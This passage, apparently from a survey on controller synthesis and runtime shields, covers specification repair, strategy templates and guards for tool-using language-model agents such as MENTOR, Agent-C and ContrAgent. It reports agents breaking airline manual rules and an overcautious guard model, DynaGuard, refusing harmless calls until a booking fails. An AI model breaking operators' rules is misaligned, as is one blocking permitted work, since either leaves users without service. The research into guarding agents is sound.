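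That score is over 98% of the maximum, yet the controller may violate nine of the 23 soft requirements infinitely often. With 23 soft requirements, each is worth up to 553 points, and one that holds only infinitely often loses 24 of them. The missing 216 points can only mean that nine requirements ended up at this level. A designer should therefore read the relaxed formulas as well as the score. Dimitrova and colleagues consider these formulas an advantage of their method over earlier work by Takashi Tomita and others, which optimises a weighted sum of long-run averages. With that earlier method, the designer has to inspect the finished controller to learn how far it satisfies each requirement.

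The scoring also counts how often a controller breaks a rule, but not how badly. A guide that enters the office once and a car that hits one pedestrian would both earn the points for "from some step on", and so would a controller that breaks its rule a thousand times before it stops. Soft requirements therefore suit rules whose violation is a nuisance. If a single violation is a disaster, the rule belongs among the hard requirements, and if the hard requirements then conflict, the designer needs to know that no controller exists. (Probabilistic shields relax safety in a different way, by accepting a limited risk at each step.)

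Earlier researchers had looked for plans that violate prioritised rules as little as possible. In the 2013 work of Jana Tumova and others, nothing in the environment works against the robot, so the problem amounts to finding the best path through a graph. Dimitrova and colleagues require the score to hold against every behaviour of the environment, which makes the search much harder.

### When the environment breaks an assumption

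Sometimes a designer discovers only after deployment that a specification has to change, because the environment violates an assumption. The specification then no longer requires the controller to meet its guarantees. The recovery method for the Stretch robot handled such violations by looking for new skills where necessary. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, instead weaken the guarantees if they have to. Their method applies to GR(1), the fragment of LTL that allows efficient synthesis.

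They weaken a rule of the form "always, if p then q" in three ways. They can add a condition to p, so that the rule applies less often, add an alternative to q, or put F in front of q, so that it need only hold eventually. Their program uses these changes as follows:

1. Find the assumptions that the observed behaviour violates, and generate weaker versions that allow it.
2. If any of the resulting specifications is realizable, combine the best ones and stop.
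3. Otherwise, compute a plan by which the environment defeats the controller, and extract some example runs from it.
4. Generate weaker guarantees that these runs satisfy. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every line of search has led to a realizable specification.
5. Discard every result that is weaker than another, and merge the rest.

They prefer stronger guarantees when two results have the same assumptions, and stronger assumptions when the guarantees are the same. The second preference reverses the usual advice, since a controller that works under weaker assumptions works in more situations. They argue that one surprising observation is little evidence of what else the environment may do. If the program commits to one very weak assumption and a later observation contradicts it, allowing both may mean giving up a guarantee that a more cautious choice would have kept. However, the environment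 is more likely to break a strong assumption again, and the controller is then again not required to meet its guarantees until the next repair.

Georgescu and colleagues tested the program on five small specifications, each with one observed violation. They compared it with a simpler method that deletes the violated assumptions and then deletes as few guarantees as possible.

| Specification | Realizable candidates found | Guarantees lost by deletion | Guarantees changed by the program |
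|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 21 | none | none |
| Two traffic lights | 21 | none | none |
| One traffic light | 3 | the road is clear again and again | none |
| Bus arbiter | 546 | no grants while the bus is locked | none |
| Mine pump | 3,762 | the water rule or the methane rule | the methane rule |

By their criteria, the program's result was better in all five cases. In the arbiter, the specification assumed that the bus is never locked, but then someone locked it. Deletion removes both this assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus, which was the only protection the lock offered. The program keeps every guarantee and replaces the assumption with two others, that the bus is unlocked again and again and that it is locked only when there are no requests or grants. The second assumption exactly matches the single observation, and a lock during a request would violate it.

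### The mine pump

The pump in a coal mine must switch on after the water gets too high and switch off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict. Fixing this by deletion means dropping either the methane rule, which gives a pump that always runs, or the water rule, which gives one that never runs. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a person would keep the methane rule and weaken the water rule to "if the water is high and there is no methane, switch the pump on". They show that the resulting specification is realizable.

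The specification the program produced, printed in the appendix, keeps the water rule but loosens the methane rule, so the pump may now run in methane if the water is also high. It adds the assumption that high water and methane do not occur together while the pump is running. However, the summary of results lists the pump's guarantees as equivalent to the originals.

The repaired specification is realizable only because the controller can respond to high water and methane appearing together by running the pump despite the methane. Suppose it leaves the pump off instead. At the next step, the water rule requires the pump to be on, while the methane rule requires it to be off unless both dangers are still present. The environment can then remove one danger and force the controller to break a rule. The controller can avoid this only by switching the pump on at the moment both dangers appear.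 Doing so makes the new assumption false, and from then on the controller no longer has to meet its requirements.

This is a concrete case of the main objection to automatic weakening, which is that the repair may remove the protection that mattered. Preferring the smallest change did not prevent this, because a change that is small in logical terms can still be dangerous. Georgescu and colleagues use the mine pump to show that a program working only with formulas cannot determine which of two guarantees prevents an explosion, and they recommend leaving such choices to someone who knows the application. Yet they also count it as an advantage that the program returned a single result for the pump, so that nobody had to choose.

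Making the methane rule hard would have excluded this result while still allowing the repair a person would choose. A condition such as non-conflictingness, which bans controllers that falsify their own assumptions, would also have excluded it. Ranking the guarantees by priority could also help, but Georgescu and colleagues warn that an industrial specification may have very many guarantees, and that the people ranking them may not understand the details well enough. Their search is too slow to run while a system waits for a new controller, so they suggest computing repairs in advance for failures that engineers can foresee. That would also give someone time to read each repair before a controller uses it.

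## Strategy templates: many correct strategies in one object (from 2023)

A designer who changes a requirement usually has to run the synthesis tool again, because an ordinary strategy describes only one way to win. In 2023 Anand and colleagues introduced strategy templates, which keep the alternatives as well. A template is a short list of rules about the controller's moves, and every strategy that follows the rules wins. The rules are of the same three kinds that permissive assumptions impose on the environment, now applied to the controller. They treat the game as a graph, in which an edge is a move from one state to another:

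- Unsafe edges: G ¬e (never take e).
- Co-live edges: FG ¬e (eventually stop taking e).
- Live groups: GF src(H) → GF H, where H is a set of edges and src(H) contains the states where they start (if the run keeps returning to these states, keep taking edges of H).

For the ferry that must eventually leave the pier, a template needs only one rule, a live group containing the edge "go". This rules out waiting forever but allows every finite wait. No permissive strategy can do this, but a template can because its rules apply to the whole run. The template sets no deadline, however, so whoever chooses the moves must make sure that the ferry leaves at some point.

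### Finding the rules

Suppose the controller has to visit a set of goal states again and again. The algorithm finds the rules by working outwards from the goal:

1. Solve the game in the usual way. Mark every controller edge that leaves the winning region as unsafe, and ignore the states outside the region from then on.
2. Add to the goal set all states from which the run must reach it, whatever either side does.
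3. Find the controller's states that have an edge into the enlarged set. Make all these edges one live group, and add the states to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set covers the winning region.

For a game with *n* states and *m* edges this takes O(nm) time. Parity games need a recursive version that also produces co-live edges. In each case, the worst-case time is the same as for the standard algorithm that computes a single strategy.

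Anand and colleagues illustrate the rules with a game with six states, *a* to *f*. The controller moves at *a* and *d*. From *a* it can stay or go to *b*, *c* or *d*, and from *d* it can go to *a*, *b* or *e*. At *b* the environment chooses between *a* and *d*. After *e*, the controller can no longer avoid *f*, and the run also returns to *b*.

| Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|
| never visit *f* | *d*→*e* is unsafe |
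| visit *c* or *d* again and again | *a*→*c* and *a*→*d* form a live group |
| visit *b* only finitely often | *a*→*b*, *d*→*b* and *d*→*e* are co-live |

For the second requirement, the algorithm starts with the goal set {*c*, *d*}. The controller can step into this set from *a*, so the two edges from *a* become a live group and *a* joins the set. Now *b* leads only to states in the set, so it joins too, followed by *e* and *f*, and the one live group is enough.

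The controller can satisfy all three requirements by following all the rules at once. It may stay at *a* for a while and visit *b* a few times, as long as it keeps going to *c* or *d* and eventually stops going to *b*.

The template also helps when an action fails. Suppose the controller only has to meet the second requirement and does so by moving back and forth between *a* and *d*. If the edge *a*→*d* becomes unavailable, an ordinary strategy no longer works, and the tool has to solve the game again. In the template, *a*→*c* belongs to the same live group, so the controller can switch to it immediately. If *a*→*c* fails as well, no strategy can win from *a*, because the environment can answer every visit to *b* by returning to *a*.

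### What a template leaves out

Templates for safety requirements are maximally permissive, but those for recurrence goals are not. For example, with only the states *a*, *b* and *d*, and a requirement to visit *d* infinitely often, the algorithm produces a live group that contains just *a*→*d*. One winning controller goes from *a* to *b* if it has just come from *d*, and from *a* to *d* if it has just come from *b*. But if the environment always moves from *b* to *d*, the run circles through *a*, *b* and *d* without ever using *a*→*d*, which breaks the live-group rule.

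In 2015 Joachim Klein, Christel Baier and Sascha Klüppelholz had already found a representation that captures every winning strategy. According to Anand and colleagues, it is more complicated than strategy templates, takes longer to compute, and loses many solutions when a designer combines several requirements.

A program can easily extract a working controller from a template by deleting the unsafe and co-live edges and having the controller take each state's remaining edges in turn. Extraction takes time proportional to the number of edges. It works if the template is free of conflicts, meaning that after the deletion every state keeps at least one edge and every state in src(H) keeps at least one edge of H. A template for a single requirement is always free of conflicts. The extracted controller is stricter than the template because it never uses a co-live edge, even though a few uses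 would do no harm.

### Adding requirements one at a time

Templates for different requirements can conflict when combined. If one template makes an edge co-live and another needs that edge for a live group, the controller may be unable to follow both. The tool PeSTel then adds a requirement that the run eventually stop visiting the states where the conflict occurs, and recomputes the templates.

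This repair can rule out solutions. In the game with six states, suppose the controller may visit *b* only finitely often, and must also either visit *b* infinitely often or eventually stay at *a* forever. It can satisfy both requirements from every state by going to *a* and staying there. But the template for the second requirement includes only the option of visiting *b* infinitely often, as a live group of edges that lead to *b*, and the other template marks all of these edges as co-live. PeSTel therefore requires the run to abandon *a* and *d*, and reports that the controller cannot win from any state. Any strategy that PeSTel returns is correct, but the method is incomplete because it may return none when one exists.

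Anand and colleagues compared PeSTel with GenZiel, a complete algorithm for combinations of parity conditions. They adapted games from the annual synthesis competition and stopped each run after ten seconds.

| Test | Mean time, PeSTel | Mean time, GenZiel | Games in which PeSTel was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 games, all requirements at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
| 1,400 games, all requirements at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
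| The same 1,400 games, one requirement at a time | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

When all requirements were given at once, PeSTel was usually faster than GenZiel, but its average time was worse because it was slow on games that the controller cannot win from any state. GenZiel detects these games early. When requirements arrived one at a time, GenZiel had to start again after each one, while PeSTel reused its templates.

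PeSTel found the complete winning region in every game it finished. In the larger set of games, it timed out on one when given all requirements at once and on two when given them one at a time. Its incompleteness therefore did not matter in these games, but the requirements added to the 1,400 games were random. Requirements that engineers write for the same machine may conflict more often or less often.

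Anand and colleagues also tested over 200 games by making randomly chosen edges unavailable. Most games had no conflicts even with 30% of the edges unavailable, and the conflicts that did occur affected very few states. When a conflict occurs, the program solves the reduced game from scratch, so the method is complete for permanent faults.

### Shields that push towards a goal

A shield that enforces liveness has to overrule "wait" at some point, even if the pilot was about to leave anyway. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, avoid a sudden intervention by changing the odds a little at each step. STARs, short for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields, work with a finished policy that assigns a probability to each action, as many learning algorithms produce. Let μ(a) be the probability of action *a* in the current state. The shield first computes

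- 0, if *a* is unsafe;
- μ(a) − γ · c, if *a* is co-live, where *c* is the number of times the run has already taken *a* in this state;
- μ(a) + γ · c, if *a* belongs to a live group, where *c* is the number of visits to the group's source states since the run last took an action from the group;
- μ(a) for all other actions.

It then replaces negative values by 0 and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold θ, and rescales again. The parameter γ determines how strongly the shield influences the choice of action.

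Suppose the ferry's pilot leaves with probability 0.1 at each step, and θ is 0.05. The shield then changes the probability of leaving as follows:

| Waits so far | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 170 | 1 | – |

The threshold guarantees that the ferry departs after finitely many steps. In effect, the shield imposes a deadline, like the counters in earlier permissive strategies, but the ferry will almost always leave well before it. An operator can also change γ while the system is running, for example to send a robot to its charging station urgently when its battery is low.

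The shield needs a graph of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities, the rewards or how the policy was trained. Designers can add requirements during operation by combining templates, as with PeSTel.

STARs also inherit the gaps in the templates. In the game with *a*, *b* and *d*, the controller that reaches *d* by way of *b* may already satisfy the requirement, but the shield still counts its visits to *a* and pushes it towards the direct edge. The threshold can also remove harmless actions that the policy rarely takes.

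### How much reward the shield costs

Anand and colleagues prove that the loss of reward can be as small as the designer likes. For every ε > 0, some values of γ and θ keep the shielded policy's expected reward within ε of the original policy's. The conditions depend on how the policy counts rewards:

- If later rewards count for less, the controller must be able to win from every state.
- If the policy maximises the average reward per step, every state must also be reachable from every other, and the requirement must be to visit certain states again and again.
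- For average rewards and a general parity condition, the controller must in addition be able to get from any state with an odd priority to one with a higher, even priority. (In this version of the condition, the largest recurring priority decides.)

The states have to be connected because a robot must be able to leave the area where it earns rewards, visit the goal and come back. If the goal were behind a one-way door, the robot could never earn rewards again after its first visit.

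Anand and colleagues point out, however, that under the conditions for average rewards, a policy that gives every action a positive probability satisfies the requirement with probability 1 even without a shield. Such a policy eventually reaches the goal, but possibly very seldom. In these cases the shield makes visits more frequent, which leaves less time for earning rewards. A larger γ favors frequent visits over reward.

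The experiments measured this trade-off. In the FactoryBot benchmark, a robot moves through a square grid with random walls, following a policy that maximises its average reward. The shield must make it keep visiting a marked region. The tests used 383 grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells, with the marked region far from the rewards in 189 grids and close to them in 194. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. The experiments compared the shield with a simpler method that made the robot's policy slightly more random.

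At a similar average reward, the robot with the shield visited the region much more often than the one with added randomness, which always visited it very rarely. Raising γ increased visits and reduced reward, and the effect was stronger when the region was far away. Anand and colleagues did not compare STARs with other shields because the tools for the two closest approaches were not accessible.

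They also applied the shield to a simulated moon lander whose policy landed safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. The liveness shield guided the lander to the pad, whereas a safety shield would have had nothing to correct.

### When both sides move at once

In all these games, the controller and the environment take turns, but two robots in the same room act at the same time. In *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026) extend templates to games in which both sides choose simultaneously, and call the result ConSTels.

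In their example, two robots circle a small grid of green and white cells. At each step, each robot moves clockwise or anticlockwise without knowing what the other will do. The controlled robot has to reach a green cell alone. If it follows a fixed plan, the other robot can always prevent this, so it must choose at random, with some chance of going either way. With equal odds, it succeeds on half of its attempts. After a failure it needs one step before it can try again, so the expected number of steps E satisfies E = 1 + ½(1 + E), which gives E = 3.

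A live group in such a game has to specify probabilities. For each possible move of the opponent, it lists the controller's actions that would make progress against that move. Let pᵢ be the smallest total probability that the controller gives to any of these lists on its i-th visit to the group's states. The rule is that if the visits never end, then

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … = ∞.

Even if every pᵢ is positive, the robot may not escape with probability 1. Suppose it chooses its less likely direction with probability 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, and an opponent that always guards against the more likely direction stops the robot forever with probability (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 0.29. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite and the robot escapes with probability 1.

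By contrast, the probabilities of taking co-live actions must have a finite sum. If the robot must eventually remain alone on a green cell, it may leave with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, because it will almost surely leave only finitely often.

ConSTels cover safety, visiting certain states again and again, and eventually staying within certain states. The safety rules are again maximally permissive, but the others are not. For example, in one of the paper's games, the opponent has three moves, and the template requires the controller to give positive probability to an action against each. This excludes a controller that wins by mixing only two actions, *a* and *b*, because the template also requires action *x*.

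Anand and colleagues converted 171 games from the synthesis competition into games with simultaneous moves. Their tool was slower on many of these than PeSTel was on the originals, often by orders of magnitude for the larger games. They attribute this partly to the programming language and partly to the problem being harder.

Another experiment measured how often templates conflict, using four games with 26 to 55 states and random additional goals. Adding one goal of the form "visit these states again and again" to another of the same form caused conflicts in at most 36% of the combinations, whatever the size of the goal. Conflicts were more common with several additional goals, or with goals that require the run to eventually stay within certain states. When templates conflict, the method finds no strategy, even though the goals may still be compatible.

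In another test, the controlled robot in the grid observed how often its opponent moved clockwise and adjusted its own probabilities for the two directions, keeping both above zero. Over 10,000 simulations against opponents with fixed habits, it often needed noticeably fewer than three steps. The template makes these adjustments safe because the robot still reaches its goal with probability 1 even if it guesses wrong about its opponent.

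### One controller for many plants

Strategy templates describe many strategies for one game, but the game changes if the plant (the machine or workspace) changes. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) starts from the specification alone and computes a universal controller that a designer can later adapt to any plant. In this setting, the plant is known and only the environment is unpredictable.

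A universal controller attaches a condition, called a prophecy, to each output. It may choose an output only if the plant satisfies that output's condition. In a small example, the controller must output the same value as the plant for as long as an external signal stays on. It must choose before the plant's output is known, so no single ordinary controller works with every plant. The universal controller outputs "true" if the plant is about to output "true", and "false" if the plant is about to output "false". Once a designer supplies a model of the plant, a program can check which condition holds.

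Formally, a prophecy is a set of plants. For a state *q* of the specification's automaton and an output α, it is

κ(q, α) = { P : some controller that starts with α keeps every run of plant P from q safe }.

This condition depends on everything the plant may do later. For instance, if a processor would break down permanently after its first task, the prophecy for "use this processor" may fail even though the first task would run normally.

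Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that, for safety specifications, the universal controller is correct and most permissive. This means that for every plant that some controller can keep safe, the controllers that follow the prophecies are exactly the correct ones. For a single plant, this gives no more freedom than the ordinary algorithm for safety games, but the result holds for all plants at once. If adaptation to a plant fails, the violated prophecy shows which property of the plant caused the failure.

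The tool UniCon represents each prophecy by a tree automaton, which reads the plant's possible behaviour as a branching tree. This automaton has only two more states than the specification's automaton. To adapt the controller, UniCon explores the plant step by step and checks the prophecy of each candidate output. The total time is doubly exponential in the length of the specification, as usual, but only linear in the size of the plant.

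Finkbeiner and colleagues tested UniCon on grids of increasing size, in which a robot must avoid walls and a second robot. They used three specifications: one that forbids all collisions, one that adds information about when collisions can occur, and one that restricts only the first three steps. UniCon scaled well to larger grids in each case, while the running time of standard synthesis soon became prohibitive. The gain was largest for the third specification, because its prophecies only need to cover those three steps.

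On 68 problems from the synthesis competition, the two methods took similar amounts of time. The plants in these problems are small, so there was little time to save.

UniCon is fast partly because it moves on to the next state once it has found a permitted response to each output of the environment. As a result, the controller that runs on the plant may contain only a few of the correct choices, although the universal controller contains all of them. In the tests, standard synthesis built the whole combination of plant and specification before solving the game, so the comparison does not show how much of the speedup comes from the prophecies and how much from exploring only part of the plant.

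### Learning the conditions from examples

Exact prophecies can be hard to compute and to read. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with short formulas learned from example plants.

The main example is a scheduler for two processors. Every task must go to one of them at the next step, and a busy processor may not receive one. In the example plant, a processor is busy for one step after it receives a task. An ordinary synthesis tool would typically return a controller that alternates between the processors, which is correct for this plant but may fail on another. The exact prophecy for "use processor 1" is a complicated tree automaton, while the learned prophecy is the condition "processor 1 is not busy".

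The program, UCLearn, keeps two approximations of each prophecy. One contains plants for which the output is certainly correct, and it starts empty. The other contains plants for which the output might be correct, and it starts with all plants. UCLearn then proceeds as follows:

1. Solve the game for an example plant.
2. For each state of the plant and each possible output, record whether the output is correct there. Treat the plant started from that state as a positive or negative example.
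3. Learn a formula in the branching-time logic CTL that holds for all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.
4. Use this formula as the prophecy.

The exact prophecy would also separate the examples, but a much simpler formula is often enough. In experiments by Finkbeiner and colleagues, the learned formulas were much more compact than the tree automata and still worked for plants outside the examples.

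The resulting controller is correct and most permissive for the plants it has learned from, but it may be incorrect for a new one. Suppose a plant signals "busy" only after a processor is overloaded. The rule "processor 1 is not busy" then allows a harmful assignment. UCLearn therefore checks each controller against the new plant, and if the check fails, it adds the plant to its examples and learns again. In this case, it learns a rule that checks one step ahead for an overload instead of relying on the signal.

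This check protects against rules that allow too much, but not against overly restrictive ones. If a learned formula excludes a harmless output on a new plant but leaves another output available, the controller still passes the check, and nothing prompts UCLearn to revise the formula.

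## Tool-using language-model agents (from 2025)

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as programs that book flights or issue refunds. The model writes each call as text, other software executes it, and the model reads the result before writing the next call. Companies already have manuals for such tasks, written for human staff, but agents often break the rules in them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) included an airline's rules in GPT-4o's instructions, and the model still broke a checkable rule in 52% of tasks. The newer GPT-5 did so in 20%.

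Developers therefore put a guard between the agent and its tools, and the problem of needless strictness returned. A post-shield for a learning system replaces a forbidden action with a safe one, but many guards for language-model agents only refuse the call and leave the model to choose another action. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight booking supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether each call complies with a policy. DynaGuard refused 50 calls in a row, including harmless look-ups, because the agent had not asked the customer for confirmation, which the manual required only for certain tasks. The agent kept repeating the same three calls and never booked the flight.

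Other guards ignore what has happened so far. Progent examines only the arguments of each call, although a language model may rewrite its rules during the task. Under one manual, an agent may install a program only after checking its category and scanning it for vulnerabilities. Over all runs in this domain, the same call changed from forbidden to allowed only once. Without such a change, the guard must either forbid an installation that has become harmless or allow one that is still dangerous.

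### From a travel manual to a strategy template

Anand, Chatzi and their co-authors published MENTOR in October 2026. It is a shield that uses the strategy templates described in the previous section to block tool calls and recommend the next step. In their main example, an agent has to book a trip from Toronto to Chicago for a traveller who asks for business class but gives no urgent reason. The manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left.

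The first two rules become LTL formulas, and a third formula requires the agent to finish the job:

- ¬(train ∨ flight) W checked
- G(short → G ¬flight)
- F(train-confirmed ∨ flight-confirmed)

W is "weak until", which works like U except that the right-hand side does not have to happen. The first formula therefore forbids bookings until the agent has checked the distance. Without the last formula, an agent could check the distance and stop, which is another case of empty satisfaction. Because these runs are finite, F means "before the agent ends the session by calling 'done'".

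MENTOR tracks each route separately. Otherwise, a distance check for Toronto–Chicago would also permit a booking to Montreal, and one short route would rule out flights on every route.

The rule about business class concerns an argument of the booking call. Arguments can be arbitrary text or numbers, which LTL cannot describe, so MENTOR writes this rule as a constraint:

class = business → business-allowed

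An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, checks the constraint and can also suggest an argument that would satisfy it.

MENTOR then turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses their results. In each position, the template marks some tools as unsafe and others as progressing, which means that they help to complete an open duty. For the three formulas above, the marks are:

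| Position | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| distance unknown | train, flight, done | distance check |
| under 500 km | flight, done | train |
| 500 km or more | done | train, flight |
| booking confirmed | flight, if the route is short | done |

In the example, the agent tries to book twice before it has checked the distance, and MENTOR blocks both calls. The agent then checks the distance, which is 700 km, and tries to book a business-class flight. The template permits a flight at this point, but the class constraint rules out business class, so MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy. The agent books that flight and can then end the session.

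The agent may also make safe calls that bring it no closer to a booking, such as checking the distance again. MENTOR executes them and adds a reminder of the open duty. This leaves the agent more freedom than a fixed script would. The airline could refuse every booking, so no agent can guarantee the third formula by itself. In 2026 the same group built a benchmark, *MANTRA*, by generating machine-checkable tests from manuals. In tests on it, the shield let the agent stop after 25 calls even if duties were still open.

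### Two ways to deliver the advice

The prompt shield sends its verdict as text in place of the tool's result. When it blocks a call, it quotes the rule from the manual and suggests an allowed call. This method can be used with any model, but it is effective only if the model follows the advice.

The token shield needs the probabilities with which the model chooses its next token, the short piece of text it generates at each step. It sets a token's probability to 0 if the token can lead only to unsafe tool names. If a token continues a progressing call, the shield adds η · b to its probability, where b starts at 1 and grows each time the agent delays the call. It then rescales the probabilities, as the STARs of the previous section do. With η = 0.5, as in the experiments, a token with probability 0.1 rises to 0.40 with no delay, 0.55 after one delay and 0.64 after two, if the shield removes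 no other tokens.

The token shield restricts arguments one at a time, so the model can still produce a forbidden combination. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again before executing it.

One task shows why a weak model may need the token shield. Llama 3.1, a small model, had to treat a patient who lacked magnesium, and the rules required it to check the food inventory first. The prompt shield blocked its attempt to hand over milk and recommended the inventory check. Llama did not make that check. It tried other calls, repeated the blocked one and left the patient untreated. With the token shield, it could not write the blocked call. It checked the inventory, found cheese and completed the treatment.

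### Results by model and domain

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs succeeded. By this measure, an agent that succeeds in 80% of independent runs would solve only 33% of tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in the four *MANTRA* domains without a shield, with the prompt shield and, for the models that allow it, with the token shield.

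| Model | Company operations | Treating patients | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0 / 21 / 38 | 7 / 9 / 42 | 5 / 18 / 30 | 34 / 36 / 57 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 28 / 64 / 55 | 44 / 77 / 37 | 16 / 28 / 40 | 32 / 57 / 61 |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 62 / 72 / 66 | 56 / 65 / 58 | 39 / 40 / 18 | 50 / 64 / 55 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 55 / 77 / 57 | 42 / 79 / 65 | 18 / 25 / 25 | 41 / 66 / 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62 / 77 | 49 / 63 | 21 / 40 | 34 / 61 |
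| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 / 72 | 58 / 72 | 23 / 26 | 55 / 64 |

With the prompt shield, the small Gemma 4 solved more tasks in every domain than either proprietary model did without one, though only narrowly in retail. Gains in retail were mostly small. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by 3 points and Qwen3.6 by 1, and the token shield left Qwen3.6 well below its unshielded score. The standard errors are mostly between 5 and 8 points, and unshielded scores vary between experiments in the same paper. For instance, Qwen3 solved 28% of the operations tasks in one experiment and 45% in another. A gain of less than 10 points for any single model is therefore weak evidence that the shield helped it.

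The improvement was larger on AgentOrca, a benchmark from another group. The prompt shield raised Llama 3.1 from 0% to 76% in banking and from 0% to 85% in healthcare. Qwen3.6 started higher and improved less, from 82% to 90% in banking and from 87% to 92% in healthcare.

Anand and colleagues also compared MENTOR with DynaGuard, Progent and the rule language of *AgentSpec* (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun. In the paper's own tests, *AgentSpec* prevented unsafe executions by code-writing agents in over 90% of cases and added only milliseconds of delay. The next table shows the percentage of single runs that succeeded on *MANTRA*, averaged over the four open-weight models (the first four in the table above).

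| Guard | Company operations | Treating patients | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 51 | 31 | 45 |
| DynaGuard | 36 | 48 | 26 | 36 |
| Progent | 58 | 48 | 34 | 46 |
| AgentSpec | 65 | 48 | 39 | 51 |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 76 | 72 | 48 | 65 |
| MENTOR, token shield | 69 | 70 | 49 | 63 |

Agents did worse with DynaGuard than with no guard in all four domains. AgentSpec did better than MENTOR in two of the sixteen combinations of model and domain, both with Qwen3.6, the largest of the four models. In company operations, 84% of Qwen3.6's runs succeeded with AgentSpec and 79% with the prompt shield. A capable model may need less help to find an alternative after a refusal. Even so, a refusal without advice often led to a bad outcome. On one business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden request in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent then booked nothing.

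These comparisons depend on what the benchmarks check. A third benchmark, SOP-Bench, does not check the arguments of tool calls. Anand and colleagues found that 68% of the patient registrations it counted as successes for the unshielded Qwen3 contained data that contradicted the agent's own look-ups. They left these scores out of their main results.

### Checking rules without solving a game

Two other designs enforce temporal rules without computing a strategy. They differ from a game mainly in how far they look ahead.

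*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced Agent-C, which has a rule language with predicates such as Before and After. One rule for a shop lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up the customer and confirmed that the order is theirs. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the session record and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With open-weight models it can return to the start of the faulty call and keep the earlier work, but with closed models it has to resend the whole prompt.

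Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows leaves at least one compliant continuation, and that every session that ends normally obeys the rules. However, a session can also end in an error state with obligations unmet. Suppose an agent must close every case it opens, and may close a case only after a compliance tool has approved it. Agent-C lets the agent open a case before it has approval, because the tool might approve. If the tool refuses, the agent can no longer finish correctly. Agent-C checks that the specification is satisfiable, meaning that the agent can comply under some tool responses, whereas a realizable specification is one it can meet whatever the tools return. A strategy computed from the game would obtain the approval before opening the case.

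Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service. The table shows results for the model Qwen3-32B. "Compliant" is the percentage of tasks without a rule violation, and "useful" is the percentage in which the agent also completed the task.

| Guard | Retail: compliant | Retail: useful | Airline: compliant | Airline: useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 26 | 35 | 17 |
| DynaGuard | 77 | 10 | 69 | 17 |
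| AgentSpec | 84 | 37 | 79 | 39 |
| Agent-C | 100 | 53 | 100 | 36 |

The proof already implies 100% compliance, so the usefulness columns are more informative. DynaGuard doubled compliance on the retail tasks but cut usefulness by more than half. Agent-C improved both compliance and usefulness, although AgentSpec was slightly more useful on the airline tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, which already complied with the rules in 93% of retail tasks, Agent-C raised usefulness from 77% to 80%.

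Removing the ability to go back within a call lowered the smaller Qwen3-8B's usefulness in retail from 42% to 37% and made it write about two thirds more text. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task takes 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without a guard. Agent-C also discards a call if the solver has no answer within two minutes, which could block a harmless call.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) describes ContrAgent, which looks less far ahead. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent, both written in LTL over finite runs. After every event, ContrAgent rewrites each formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy, and it blocks a call that would reduce a guarantee to "false". The refusal can include a suggested replacement or a required next step. At the end of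 the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unmet obligations.

ContrAgent checks its contracts one by one, so an agent can reach a state where every next action violates one of them. Suppose one contract requires a log entry immediately after every refund, and another forbids log entries before a manager's approval. An agent that first obtains approval can satisfy both, so a test for contradictions among the contracts finds none. If the agent issues a refund without approval, it hasn't yet violated either contract, but at the next step one contract blocks the log entry and the other blocks everything else. Agent-C's solver or the deletion algorithm for safety games would have ruled out the unapproved refund. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their check may report a violation after it has become unavoidable.

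The simpler check takes a fraction of a millisecond per call. It performed well on SOPBench, a set of customer-service procedures, with an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, success is the percentage of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the percentage of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

| Condition (success / safety) | 1–2 rules | 5–6 rules | 10 or more rules | Mean over domains |
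|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 93 / 79 | 84 / 29 | 100 / 0 | 91 / 32 |
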